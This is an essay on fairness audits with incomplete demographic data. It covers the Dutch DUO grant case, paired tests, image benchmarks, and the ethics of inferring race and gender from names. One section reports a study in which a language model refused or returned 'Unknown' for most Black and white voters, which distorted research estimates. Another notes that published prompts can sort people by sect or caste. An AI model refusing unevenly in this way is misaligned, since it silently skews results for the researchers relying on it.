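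Even a high response rate can leave an audit's result in doubt. Suppose 1,800 of the invented lender's 2,000 applicants (90%) answer, 900 of each race, and the lender approved 80% of the white respondents and 60% of the Black ones. It also approved 140 of the 200 people who did not answer. If those 140 were all white and the 60 it refused were all Black, the true approval rates would be 82.7% for white applicants and 56.3% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.68. If the 140 were all Black and the 60 were all white, the rates would be 75.0% and 65.4%, a ratio of 0.87. The auditor therefore cannot be certain that the lender fails the four-fifths rule.

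Neither extreme is likely, and the lender can narrow the range by contacting a random sample of the 200 individually. This is usually more informative than sending everyone a reminder, which tends to draw replies from the same kind of people as the first request.

### Gaps that hide a subgroup

Missing answers cause the most trouble when an auditor needs to combine characteristics. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of four groups, and approves 80% of Black men and white women but 60% of Black women and white men. The approval rate is 70% for each race and each sex, so an audit that reports race and sex separately finds no gap, even though Black women are approved at 75% of the rate for Black men and white women. Finding that gap requires both answers from the same person, and if a tenth of applicants skip each question independently, nearly a fifth skip at least one.

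*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) examines audits that compare ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. The models used data from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, to predict outcomes such as income and employment. Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels from an ordinary model and four methods of reducing bias, but kept the full labels for measuring the results. The study shows how easily readers can misinterpret an audit's published figures. Because it measured results with the full labels, it cannot show how far a survey with missing answers would mismeasure a gap.

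Each figure in the table has a baseline from repeated runs with complete labels. The runs differed only in random steps, including sampling.

| What happened | Rate | Rate between ordinary reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding labels changed the recommended method | 37.3% | 53.8% |
| A race or sex gap narrowed, but results worsened for combinations of race and sex | 69.9% | 55.0% |
| The same, for the method that sets a separate cut-off for each group | 94.2% | 55.0% |
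| With that method, a different subgroup became the worst off | 73.4% | 58.4% |

Hiding labels changed the recommendation less often than rerunning the audit did. The 94.2% is also less worrying because most of those cases involved models too inaccurate for an auditor to recommend. Among models accurate enough to recommend, the rate was 61.7%, which Tomar could not distinguish from the baseline. The separate cut-offs narrowed gaps mostly by making the model worse for everyone. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points, but an audit that published only the gaps would have shown an improvement.

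Tomar proposes that every audit report nine things, including how many people's labels are missing, whether some groups lose more labels than others, results for combinations of race and sex, accuracy for the worst-off group, and how much the figures change in a rerun. New York City already requires hiring audits to cover some of this, but its rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so harm to a small subgroup could easily go unnoticed.

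### Group totals from a statistical office

A national statistical office may already hold data on the background of people who would never answer a survey, as in the Dutch student-finance case. Between 2012 and 2023, the education agency DUO checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents actually lived elsewhere. An algorithm gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180, with higher scores for vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents. Staff then went down the lists of scored students and chose whom to investigate, usually with a home visit.

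In 2023 journalists reported that lawyers had represented 376 students accused of misusing the grant, 367 of whom had a migration background. DUO commissioned an investigation from the non-profit Algorithm Audit. Neither the journalists nor the auditors could check the claim against DUO's files. The agency did not record students' origins because of the GDPR, according to *DUO CUB*, the notes that accompany the auditors' code. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) described the early evidence as based on surnames and assessments. The consultancy PwC tried migration figures by postcode but could not establish with certainty whether DUO had treated similar students alike.

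Statistics Netherlands had records of where the students and their parents were born. DUO sent it the students' data, including their citizen service numbers, and the office matched these to its own records. In May 2024 it returned totals for 1,401 groups, such as university students of a certain age who lived a certain distance from home. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. DUO and the auditors therefore never received any individual student's background.

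Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used the totals to follow the students who held the grant in February 2014 through each step. A "non-European background" here means that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

| Students in 2014 | Number | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
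| Had a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, and judged entitled to the grant | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, and judged not entitled | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a high-risk score and 6.2 times as likely to be chosen for a check. They were also three times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong. The score explains only part of the difference in checks, because among students with high-risk scores, staff chose those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. The auditors found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggested that work instructions, such as the one excluding student houses from visits, could have contributed to the difference.

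The totals also showed which inputs were responsible. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of those on the lowest vocational courses and 13.2% of those at university, and they more often lived near their parents. They were also older on average, which helped them because the algorithm treated younger students as riskier, but not by enough to offset the effects of course level and distance from parents.

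In 2019 the score alone would have passed an audit, because students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than others to be rated high risk. This was partly because DUO often did not know where their parents lived and so could not score them. Staff still chose them for checks 3.6 times as often as other students.

Algorithm Audit could not establish whether some groups misused the grant more than others, because DUO found most misuse among the students it checked most, and its random samples were too small to correct for that. The categories also counted students with, for example, grandparents from Suriname as Dutch if their parents were born in the Netherlands, so any discrimination against these students would have reduced the measured gap.

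The same case was used to test auditing without demographic data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used software that repeatedly splits people into clusters to find those whom an algorithm treats differently. It produced three clusters from the 2014 data. The algorithm had rated 50% of the 35,042 students in one cluster as high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the others. Using the official totals, the paper estimated that 41% of the students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

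This is less impressive than it sounds, because the software sorted students by the same three characteristics the algorithm used and so was bound to find something close to the algorithm's rule. Without data from Statistics Netherlands, the researchers would have known that vocational students living near home received high scores, but not the demographic makeup of that group. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts, which seems right.

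The government had apologised in March 2024, two months before the totals arrived, and later decided to reverse every penalty from the period. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) accepts that the state is liable for the damage. It offers €500 to about 12,000 people who were visited but not penalised, and €2,000 plus interest to about 10,000 who were penalised. The ministry expects this to cost €80 million, half of it for administration.

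DUO has chosen students for checks at random since June 2023. According to the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026), DUO is working on a new risk model but lacks enough reliable data from past checks to validate one. Random checks should help, because they show how common misuse is in each group without bias from the old selection method.

Other auditors may find this method hard to copy. It requires an office that holds the right data and may lawfully match it to someone else's files, and American confidentiality law makes such matching difficult even between federal agencies. A private bank would also need a legal basis for sending its customers' identifiers to that office. The auditor must decide in advance which totals to request, because she cannot check the individual records when a result puzzles her.

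### Trusted intermediaries

In June 2023 the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, proposed that independent organisations could do this job for private companies. Its report, the UK government paper on demographic data, described three versions:

- An intermediary collects people's answers once, with their permission, and shares them with any company that wants to test its service.
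- The intermediary also runs the test, so the company receives only the results.
- People keep the answers in a personal data store and decide for themselves who may use them.

The second version resembles what Statistics Netherlands did, except that an intermediary would have to persuade people to take part, which the office did not. In the Centre's research, people were happiest with a consumer rights organisation in this role and least happy with a large technology company. A company would also have to give the intermediary its own records, including details it might regard as trade secrets.

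The Centre knew of no organisation offering such a service in the UK, and the idea does not seem to have caught on since. The Centre launched a competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, alongside the report, but the winning projects, announced in 2024, dealt with bias in particular fields such as recruitment and healthcare and did not create a general demographic data service. The most likely explanation, given in the report, is that companies have legal and ethical reasons to test for bias but few commercial ones, so an intermediary would have few paying customers.

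### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor sends out applications that are alike except for a detail that signals the applicant's group, usually a name, and compares the responses. In the best-known example, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. CVs with names such as Emily and Greg received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

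Sending employers applications from invented people uses the link between names and race without inferring anyone's identity. Researchers can't misclassify an applicant called Lakisha, because she doesn't exist. They need only know that employers will probably take the name to belong to a Black woman, and they can check this by asking a separate group of people. Because the applicants are invented, they have no data protection rights, though the recruiters who reply to them do.

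Paired tests and estimates each tend to miss the kind of discrimination that the other detects well. The two versions of the invented lender are an example, if the loan officers can tell an applicant's race from the name.

| | True gap | Weighted estimate from addresses | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender decides by district | 20 points | 20 points | 0 points |
| Officers favour white applicants | 20 points | 5 points | 20 points |

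The lender that decides by district treats two applicants from Southside the same regardless of their names, so the paired test finds no difference. An auditor who ran only that test would clear a lender whose rule may well be unlawful.

Some names suggest social class as well as race, so part of a measured gap may reflect class prejudice, and people don't always associate a name with the group the researcher intended. Outside software testing, the method also needs many applications. A gap like the one in Boston and Chicago takes about 550 per group to reach statistical significance, and a single employer would notice that many. Most studies therefore measure discrimination across a whole labour market, but Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American employers and could compare individual companies. Lending is harder to test because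 a false statement in an American loan application can be a crime, so testers usually only enquire about loans.

A company can avoid most of these problems when testing its own software, because it can run thousands of invented applicants through the system in an afternoon, changing one detail at a time. AgentFairBench does something similar with AI agents. The results of such tests apply to the software but not to the staff who read its output.

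### Photographs of paid volunteers

Auditors of software that analyses images can use a dataset of people who agreed to take part. Sony AI released one, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony paid the participants, told them how it would use the images, and lets them withdraw. The participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from their faces, as the researcher labelling photographs in the ICO's example must.

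The auditor runs the software on the images and compares its mistakes across groups. For instance, Sony's researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and linked this to greater variety in their hairstyles.

A company cannot use FHIBE to find out what happens to its own customers. The dataset contains no loan decisions or job applications, and volunteers photographed for it may look quite different from people uploading a selfie to a bank. Its subgroups are also small. A group that makes up 5% of the dataset has about 99 people, and software that fails 4% of the time would fail on about four of them, too few to compare reliably with another group.

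### Bounds from public data

Without answers, totals or volunteers, an auditor can still calculate bounds on a disparity. In Ramineni and colleagues' bank example, savings, occupation and ethnicity each have two values, which makes eight combinations. The bank's records and the census table determine everything except how many people from one ethnic group have low savings in each of the two occupations. The researchers tried 100 values for each of these two numbers and calculated the bank's impact ratio in all of the possible populations, up to 10,000.

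In their simulations, the range of possible ratios was 1.8 wide on average, and the range for the gap in approval rates averaged 57 percentage points. Those ranges are too wide for most auditors to use. The method is useful when the whole range lies on one side of a threshold, as it did when the researchers tested a model trained on a well-known set of American income records, with sex as the protected characteristic. Every possible ratio was below 0.8, so the model failed the four-fifths rule whatever the missing numbers were.

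An auditor can get a single figure by assuming how the characteristics relate, for example that savings and ethnicity are unrelated among people in the same occupation. This kind of assumption produced an error in the ratio of less than 0.001 on a set of American criminal records. On the income records the error was 0.047, and another plausible assumption produced an error of 0.162. The auditor could not have determined from the two original sources which assumption to trust. The method also needs the bank's model, so it cannot be used on decisions that loan officers make themselves.

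### Which method for which audit

An organisation auditing itself should normally ask people directly, because they already fill in its forms and it can keep their answers from the staff who make decisions. If it uses software, paired tests are easy to add and may reveal direct use of a name. It cannot survey everyone about old decisions, particularly if it has lost touch with the applicants, so bounds are worth calculating before it considers inference.

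An outside auditor's choice of method depends on how much the organisation cooperates. Without cooperation, paired tests are often the only way to get direct evidence, but a test that finds no difference in treatment does not prove that outcomes are equal. A public agency that is willing to share its records can ask a statistical office for totals, as DUO did. With a private company, the auditor will usually have to rely on the company's own survey, and she should insist on seeing the approval rate of the people who did not answer it.

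Academics have more time and, in some countries, better access to data. The UK's Office for National Statistics lets accredited researchers work in a secure setting on unpublished records with names removed, and a study of a whole labour market can combine such records with paired tests. Researchers testing whether face recognition works equally well for everyone can start with FHIBE, then check the result on images more like those the software will process in use.

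## The ethics of inferring identity, and the record in academic research

Academics can often ask the people they study about their race or gender, but many estimate it from names instead. This is common in research about science itself, where researchers use databases of millions of articles to study who publishes, who gets cited and who gets thanked. Authors sign their articles to get credit, and most will never learn that someone has used their names to sort them by race.

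Critics use the term misrecognition for inferring an identity other than the one a person holds. This is a measurement problem for the researcher, but it may also wrong the person.

### Whom the tools get wrong

To measure misrecognition for *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) emailed a survey about gender and race to 139,882 people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 (14%) took it. The researchers then ran four gender tools and four race tools on the respondents' published names.

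The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong about 4.6% of authors overall. It misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, and it was wrong about 43% of Chinese women but 13% of Chinese men. The errors on Chinese names arise partly because English-language databases strip out characters and tones. A masculine and a feminine given name can both become "Wei", and more data cannot separate them. The tool also misgendered 57% of transgender authors and, because its only outputs are male and female, every non-binary author.

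The best of the race tools was right about 86% of authors, but roughly 70% of all the authors were white, and it was wrong about fewer than one in ten of those. Its error rate was similarly low for Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean authors, but between 55% and 80% for Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African authors. These figures overstate the tool's accuracy, because Lockhart and colleagues left out names for which it gave no answer and counted partial matches as correct. Parents' education was also related to the error rate, but in opposite directions for Black and Indian authors, so a single correction would not work for both.

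The people who answered may differ from the 86% who did not, and social scientists are not typical of any wider population. The overall error rates therefore won't transfer to other studies. Lockhart and colleagues expect the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to transfer better.

### What happens when researchers drop uncertain names

Many researchers try to avoid mistakes by labelling only people whose names strongly indicate their race or ethnicity. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, tested this on 1.6 million first authors at American institutions. With a 90% cut-off, every method they tried severely undercounted Black authors, and most overcounted white ones. This happens because a cut-off keeps only people with distinctive names, which are far more common in some groups than in others. About 94%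 of people with the surname Rodriguez are Hispanic, but few Black Americans have a surname as distinctive as Washington, whose bearers are 92% Black.

Suppose a database contains 800 white, 100 Asian and 100 Black authors, and a cut-off keeps 40% of the white authors, 60% of the Asian and 10% of the Black. The sample now has 320 white, 60 Asian and 10 Black authors. Even if every remaining label is right, the Black share has fallen from 10% to 2.6% and the Asian share has risen from 10% to 15.4%. Lockhart and colleagues found that a stricter cut-off doesn't solve the problem for gender either, because large differences between groups remained at 99%.

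Kozlowski and colleagues recommend counting each author fractionally, so that an author named Rodriguez adds 0.94 to the Hispanic total. They had no self-reported race data and used fractional counts as their benchmark, so the study can't establish that fractional counts are accurate. These counts probably overstate the number of Black authors, since the census figures describe everyone with a given surname and Black Americans are under-represented among academics.

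Names missing from the census list cause a further loss, affecting 18.75% of the articles. The 2022 journal version of *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* points out that most Asian recipients of American doctorates hold temporary visas, so their surnames are more likely to be missing. Leaving these authors out undercounts Asian scientists, and so does assuming that they resemble the rest. The researchers also removed the Native American and multiracial categories, which together made up about 2.5% of authors, because names are poor clues to either, so fractional counting cannot represent people in those groups.

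### Language models that leave people unlabelled

Language models can produce the same kind of loss even when the researcher sets no cut-off. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) compared three language models with seven older tools on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gave a usable label for only half of the voters who identified as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. It refused some requests and answered "Unknown" to others.

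| Self-reported group | Voters Haiku left unlabelled |
|---|---|
| Black | 75.0% |
| White | 67.5% |
| Asian | 29.4% |
| Hispanic | 18.2% |

Haiku had the highest accuracy in the comparison, at 89.3% of the voters it labelled, but it had mostly labelled the easy names. On the voters that both tools labelled, pyethnicity, an older type of tool trained on voter files, was right 90.0% of the time. A researcher who chose Haiku on accuracy alone would have estimated that 9.7% of the sample was Black, when the true figure was 25%.

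The missing voters differed from the others in age as well as race. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the gap was 10.3 years when calculated from Haiku's labels. Black voters whom Haiku marked "Unknown" were 55 on average, compared with 50 for all Black voters, perhaps because distinctively Black first names are more common among younger people. Adjusting the sample to contain the right share of each race would not correct this, because the labelled Black voters were not representative of all Black voters.

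The share of names the model labelled depended heavily on the wording of the request. With one version, it refused to label 99% of names. With another, which included a statement that the results would be aggregated for research, the share labelled rose from 50% to 82% in a test of 200 voters, but accuracy among those labelled fell from 80% to 61%. The other two models left far fewer voters unlabelled. The instruction in the main test described the voters as academic authors, which may have affected the answers, and newer models may behave differently.

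Pipal and colleagues found that choosing a better estimator helped more than choosing a better classifier. In North Carolina, Black voters were 52.9 percentage points more likely than white voters to be registered Democrats. Treating the inferred labels as correct understated this gap by 36% to 65%, whichever tool produced them. The main versions of BIRDiE, which uses surnames to estimate the gap without labelling anyone, came within three points of it. The researchers could measure these errors only because North Carolina records voters' race.

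Some recent studies still use the methods that this research warns against. *Science under Threat?* (2026), a study of economists, assigns each author the most probable race for their surname. It uses a language model to classify their gender, counting "mostly female" as female and "impossible to know" as missing. *Attribution of credit in acknowledgements*, which examines whom medical researchers thank, also assigns the most probable race. When it cannot infer a person's gender from their name, it looks for a profile photograph, and it excludes the 3% who remain unclassified. Such choices are not unusual, and any of them could change a study's results.

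Other researchers are more careful. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer scientists' collaborations, compares nine tools that infer identity from names. It calls the method "importantly fraught" and acknowledges that none of the tools could label non-binary faculty correctly. *Black Women in Medical Education Publishing* uses probabilities and combines the numbers with first-person testimony.

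### Who may say what someone is

Some critics would object to inferring identity even if the statistics were better. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) write that "attempting to infer someone's identity using names is simply unacceptable". In their view, only the person can say what their identity is. Three of the four researchers are trans and expect that the usual tools could not interpret their names. Lockhart and colleagues add that some people choose androgynous names or publish under initials so that readers won't assign them a gender, and that people find being misgendered by an algorithm more harmful than being misgendered by a person.

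The objection is strongest when a researcher writes "Black" or "male" beside a name and treats it as a fact. It is weaker when a researcher adds each person's probability to a total and then discards the individual figure, because no individual is assigned an identity. The objection still applies in part, because a tool that divides everyone between male and female will count no one as non-binary, even in an anonymous total.

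Studies of perceived identity are different because they examine other people's assumptions. Lockhart and colleagues approve of research into whether academic journals treat authors with East Asian names worse than authors with British ones, since the name is both what the researcher measures and the suspected cause of any worse treatment. Gautam and colleagues also accept studies of what people assume from names, as long as researchers don't treat the assumptions as universal.

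Perceived and self-declared race can give different but correct measures of a disparity. Suppose a recruiter sees only names, and shortlists 50% of applicants he takes to be white and 30% of those he takes to be Black. If he reads all white applicants' names as white, he shortlists 50% of them. If he reads the names of 40 out of 100 Black applicants as Black and the other 60 as white, he shortlists 12 of the first group and 30 of the second, or 42% of Black applicants. The 20-point gap by perceived race measures how he treats names, while the eight-point gap by self-declared race measures what happens to Black applicants as a group.

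Most American tools that infer race from names, however, are trained on census answers or voter rolls, so they predict the box a person would tick, which may differ from how a recruiter reads the name. A researcher studying perception has to ask people what they assume, and even then the answer may be unclear. Pipal and colleagues had an assistant look up 300 political scientists' public profiles, and the assistant could not determine a race for 63 of them. A second person coded 75 of the profiles and agreed on 86.7% of the races that could be coded.

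Asking people directly avoids most of this objection, unless staff fill in missing answers based on people's appearance, as American food stamp offices used to do.

### Whether measuring hardens the categories

Racial categories change over time, and critics worry that sorting millions of people into these categories makes the categories seem natural. Kozlowski and colleagues, who use the categories in their own work, trace them to the first US census in 1790, when officials classified people by sight and put anyone of mixed parentage in a separate class from free white people. Even after the census began relying on people's own answers, 6.1% of Americans changed their reported race or ethnicity between 2000 and 2010.

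This argument applies to probabilities as much as to labels, because the probabilities are spread over the same few categories. It also applies to perceived race and to any form with a fixed list of options. The UK government paper on demographic data makes the same point about direct collection, and notes that the government has stopped using "BAME" (black, Asian and minority ethnic) because the label hid differences between groups.

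But a form, unlike a name-inference tool, can let people describe their race or ethnicity in their own words, as 5.9% of respondents did in Lockhart and colleagues' survey. Inference would have put all of them in a standard category or dropped them. *Black Women in Medical Education Publishing* marks several racial categories with an asterisk to acknowledge their potential to oppress, which is candid but does not change how anyone is classified.

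The best reply to this argument is that people often discriminate by crude categories. A landlord who refuses Black tenants doesn't ask whether they are Yoruba or Jamaican, and a study that rejected the category "Black" on principle could not detect his discrimination. But a category that suits one study may not suit another. "Asian" might be a very poor fit for a study of attacks on people who look East Asian, because it includes Indian and Pakistani people.

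### Consent and re-use

The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of American research ethics, requires respect for persons, which normally means getting people's consent before studying them. Lockhart and colleagues think that assigning identities to people based on their names directly raises the problem of consent. Defenders can answer that the names are already public. Pipal and colleagues, who used a voter file, public profiles and published name statistics, list consent to participate as not applicable.

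Inferring race from a name is only partly justified by the name being public. A scientist who puts her name on an article agrees to let readers know she wrote it, but classifying her by race is a new use of her name. A UK government survey found that only 36% of people were fairly comfortable with organisations inferring their characteristics, and 23% were uncomfortable. The survey asked about companies and services, though, and people may feel differently about university research.

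The consent objection applies equally to probabilities and perceived race, since people have agreed to neither, though the potential harm differs. A researcher who discards the estimates has still made them without consent, but leaves no record that could embarrass or endanger anyone. However, requiring consent would exclude six in seven authors from a study if Lockhart and colleagues' response rate is typical.

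Asking people how they identify resolves the ethical problem only for the use they agreed to. Gautam and colleagues describe datasets that list language-processing researchers by name with a binary gender label. Other researchers still use these datasets, although the labels misgender some of the scientists and the lists include the former names of some who are transgender. Self-reported data could spread in the same way. A label may be accurate when published and wrong ten years later, and the person it describes has no practical way to correct every copy.

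### Labels as a danger to the people they describe

Gautam and colleagues also warn that using names to classify people into persecuted ethnic or religious groups can threaten their safety. The usual historical example, the wartime Dutch population registers, is at least as strong an argument against direct collection, because the registers recorded religion. The lower accuracy of inferred data offers little protection, since a persecutor may tolerate many mistakes and the people wrongly listed suffer too.

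Data without names can still endanger people. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the Army counts of Japanese Americans by city block, which helped it plan their removal to internment camps. The Army did not need a list of individuals because the counts showed which streets to search. Researchers who publish estimates for very small areas should consider this risk, especially if the group they study faces hostility.

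Deleting research data protects people less than it once did, because estimates are now easy to make. Pipal and colleagues paid about $28 in fees for the two commercial models to classify roughly 40,000 names each. Their third model ran offline for free and labelled more than 95% of the voters, so Haiku's refusals would not stop anyone determined to make a list. Dasanaike reports that small models trained on a language model's answers can outperform BISG and run locally at no cost.

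Publishing a method can therefore be riskier than keeping the data. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) lists every prompt it uses, including those for sorting people by religious sect in Lebanon and by caste or ethnic group elsewhere. Other researchers need the prompts to check the results. In Lebanon the added danger is probably small, because the voter roll already records sect. The danger would be greater in a country that persecutes a minority but has no list of its members.

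### The case for measuring anyway

The strongest argument for inferring identity is that discrimination continues when nobody measures it. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that demographic data can be misused, that misuse most harms the people measurement is meant to protect, and that the harm grows with the amount of data held and how long it is kept. They still conclude that LinkedIn should measure, because important biases in its AI systems would otherwise go undetected. Kozlowski and colleagues make a similar argument about science, and cite the sociologist Tukufu Zuberi's view that people have collected racial data both to maintain racial hierarchy and to dismantle it.

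This argument is persuasive where law or practice rules out asking people directly, as in American car lending. It is less persuasive for research on academics, because journals and funders could add an optional question. The argument also assumes that the measurement works. A study that drops three quarters of Black people can make them almost disappear from the record, and policymakers may take the figure as evidence that there is little to investigate. Gautam and colleagues go further and consider it unacceptable to misrepresent marginalised people, even when the aim is fairness.

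But their claim that names cannot provide trustworthy evidence about representation is too strong. When Pipal and colleagues added up pyethnicity's probabilities, the estimated Black share of their sample was within 0.3 percentage points of the true 25%. The same calculation with surnames alone gave an estimate ten points too low. Names can sometimes give a good estimate of a group's size, but a researcher can't tell a good estimate from a bad one without some self-reported data, which Gautam and colleagues say every such study needs.

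Paired tests avoid classifying anyone. In one that the UK government describes, the charity Citizens Advice sought car insurance quotes for 649 invented people, varying their names and postcodes. Prices did not differ significantly by name within a postcode area, but average quotes were higher in areas with large Black or South Asian populations. Crime, accidents and deprivation did not explain the difference. The charity could not establish the cause, but the pattern was worth investigating.

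Supporters of group-level estimates believe that these estimates harm no individual. LinkedIn's rule against assigning any member a single race reflects this view. The 2022 version of *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* makes the stronger claim that its probabilities "cannot be used to identify authors' race on an individual basis". That is nearly true for someone called Smith, but a 94% probability of belonging to one group effectively labels someone called Rodriguez.

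Group estimates avoid labeling any individual, either to themselves or to people who know them. But they don't prevent people from being harmed as members of a group, as in 1942, and a wrong total can harm a whole group by understating its disadvantage.

### What researchers are asked to do

Lockhart and colleagues say that researchers should first consider not inferring identity at all. Most researchers don't guess sexuality or disability from names, however useful the result might be, and the UK government advises against inferring sexual orientation. It considers inferring other characteristics justifiable when the inferred trait, such as perceived race, is more relevant than the real one, when nobody in the data is identifiable, or when there is no better way to get the information. The last condition needs a stricter reading than researchers often give it, because inferring identity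 from names is nearly always cheaper than running a survey.

Researchers who go ahead should report errors separately for each group. Pipal and colleagues also ask them to report what share of each group the tool labelled, how often it was right about those people and how often it was right overall. They recommend comparing tools on the same people, which is how they found that Haiku's apparent advantage over pyethnicity was not real. Lockhart and colleagues ask researchers to check accuracy in the population they are studying. This can be difficult. Measuring an error rate of about 30% to within five percentage points takes roughly 320 people from the group. At the rate Black authors answered Lockhart and colleagues' survey, a researcher would have to email more than 80,000 authors to find that many.

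They also suggest studying only groups that the tools identify well. This improves accuracy, but it would rule out many studies of Black Americans, whom the tools identify badly and who have good reason to want discrimination measured. For such studies, it is better to use probabilities with a suitable estimator, or to ask people how they identify.

Researchers can usually avoid labeling individuals, since most of their questions are about groups. When they do need individual labels, they can leave them out of published files. Pipal and colleagues released only totals for the 300 political scientists, because the coded identities were guesses about living people whom readers could look up.

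The UK government recommends consulting organisations that represent the people concerned about whether and how to make inferences. It also suggests telling people beforehand, giving them time to opt out, and letting them see the result. A university can't easily write to a million authors, but it could announce a study in advance through journals and professional associations. Consultation can also improve the categories. Gautam and colleagues want researchers to document where and when their names and categories come from, because the same name can suggest different identities in different countries. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany.

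Deleting the estimates afterwards conflicts with the research norm that other scholars should be able to check the work. Pipal and colleagues advise keeping the tool versions, prompts and raw outputs, because commercial models change and an old result may be impossible to reproduce. They plan to share the voter records without names or other direct identifiers, which is a reasonable compromise for a voter file that already lists each person's race. Where no such public record exists, a researcher could instead let a second team rerun the method under supervision, then delete the individual estimates and keep the code and totals.
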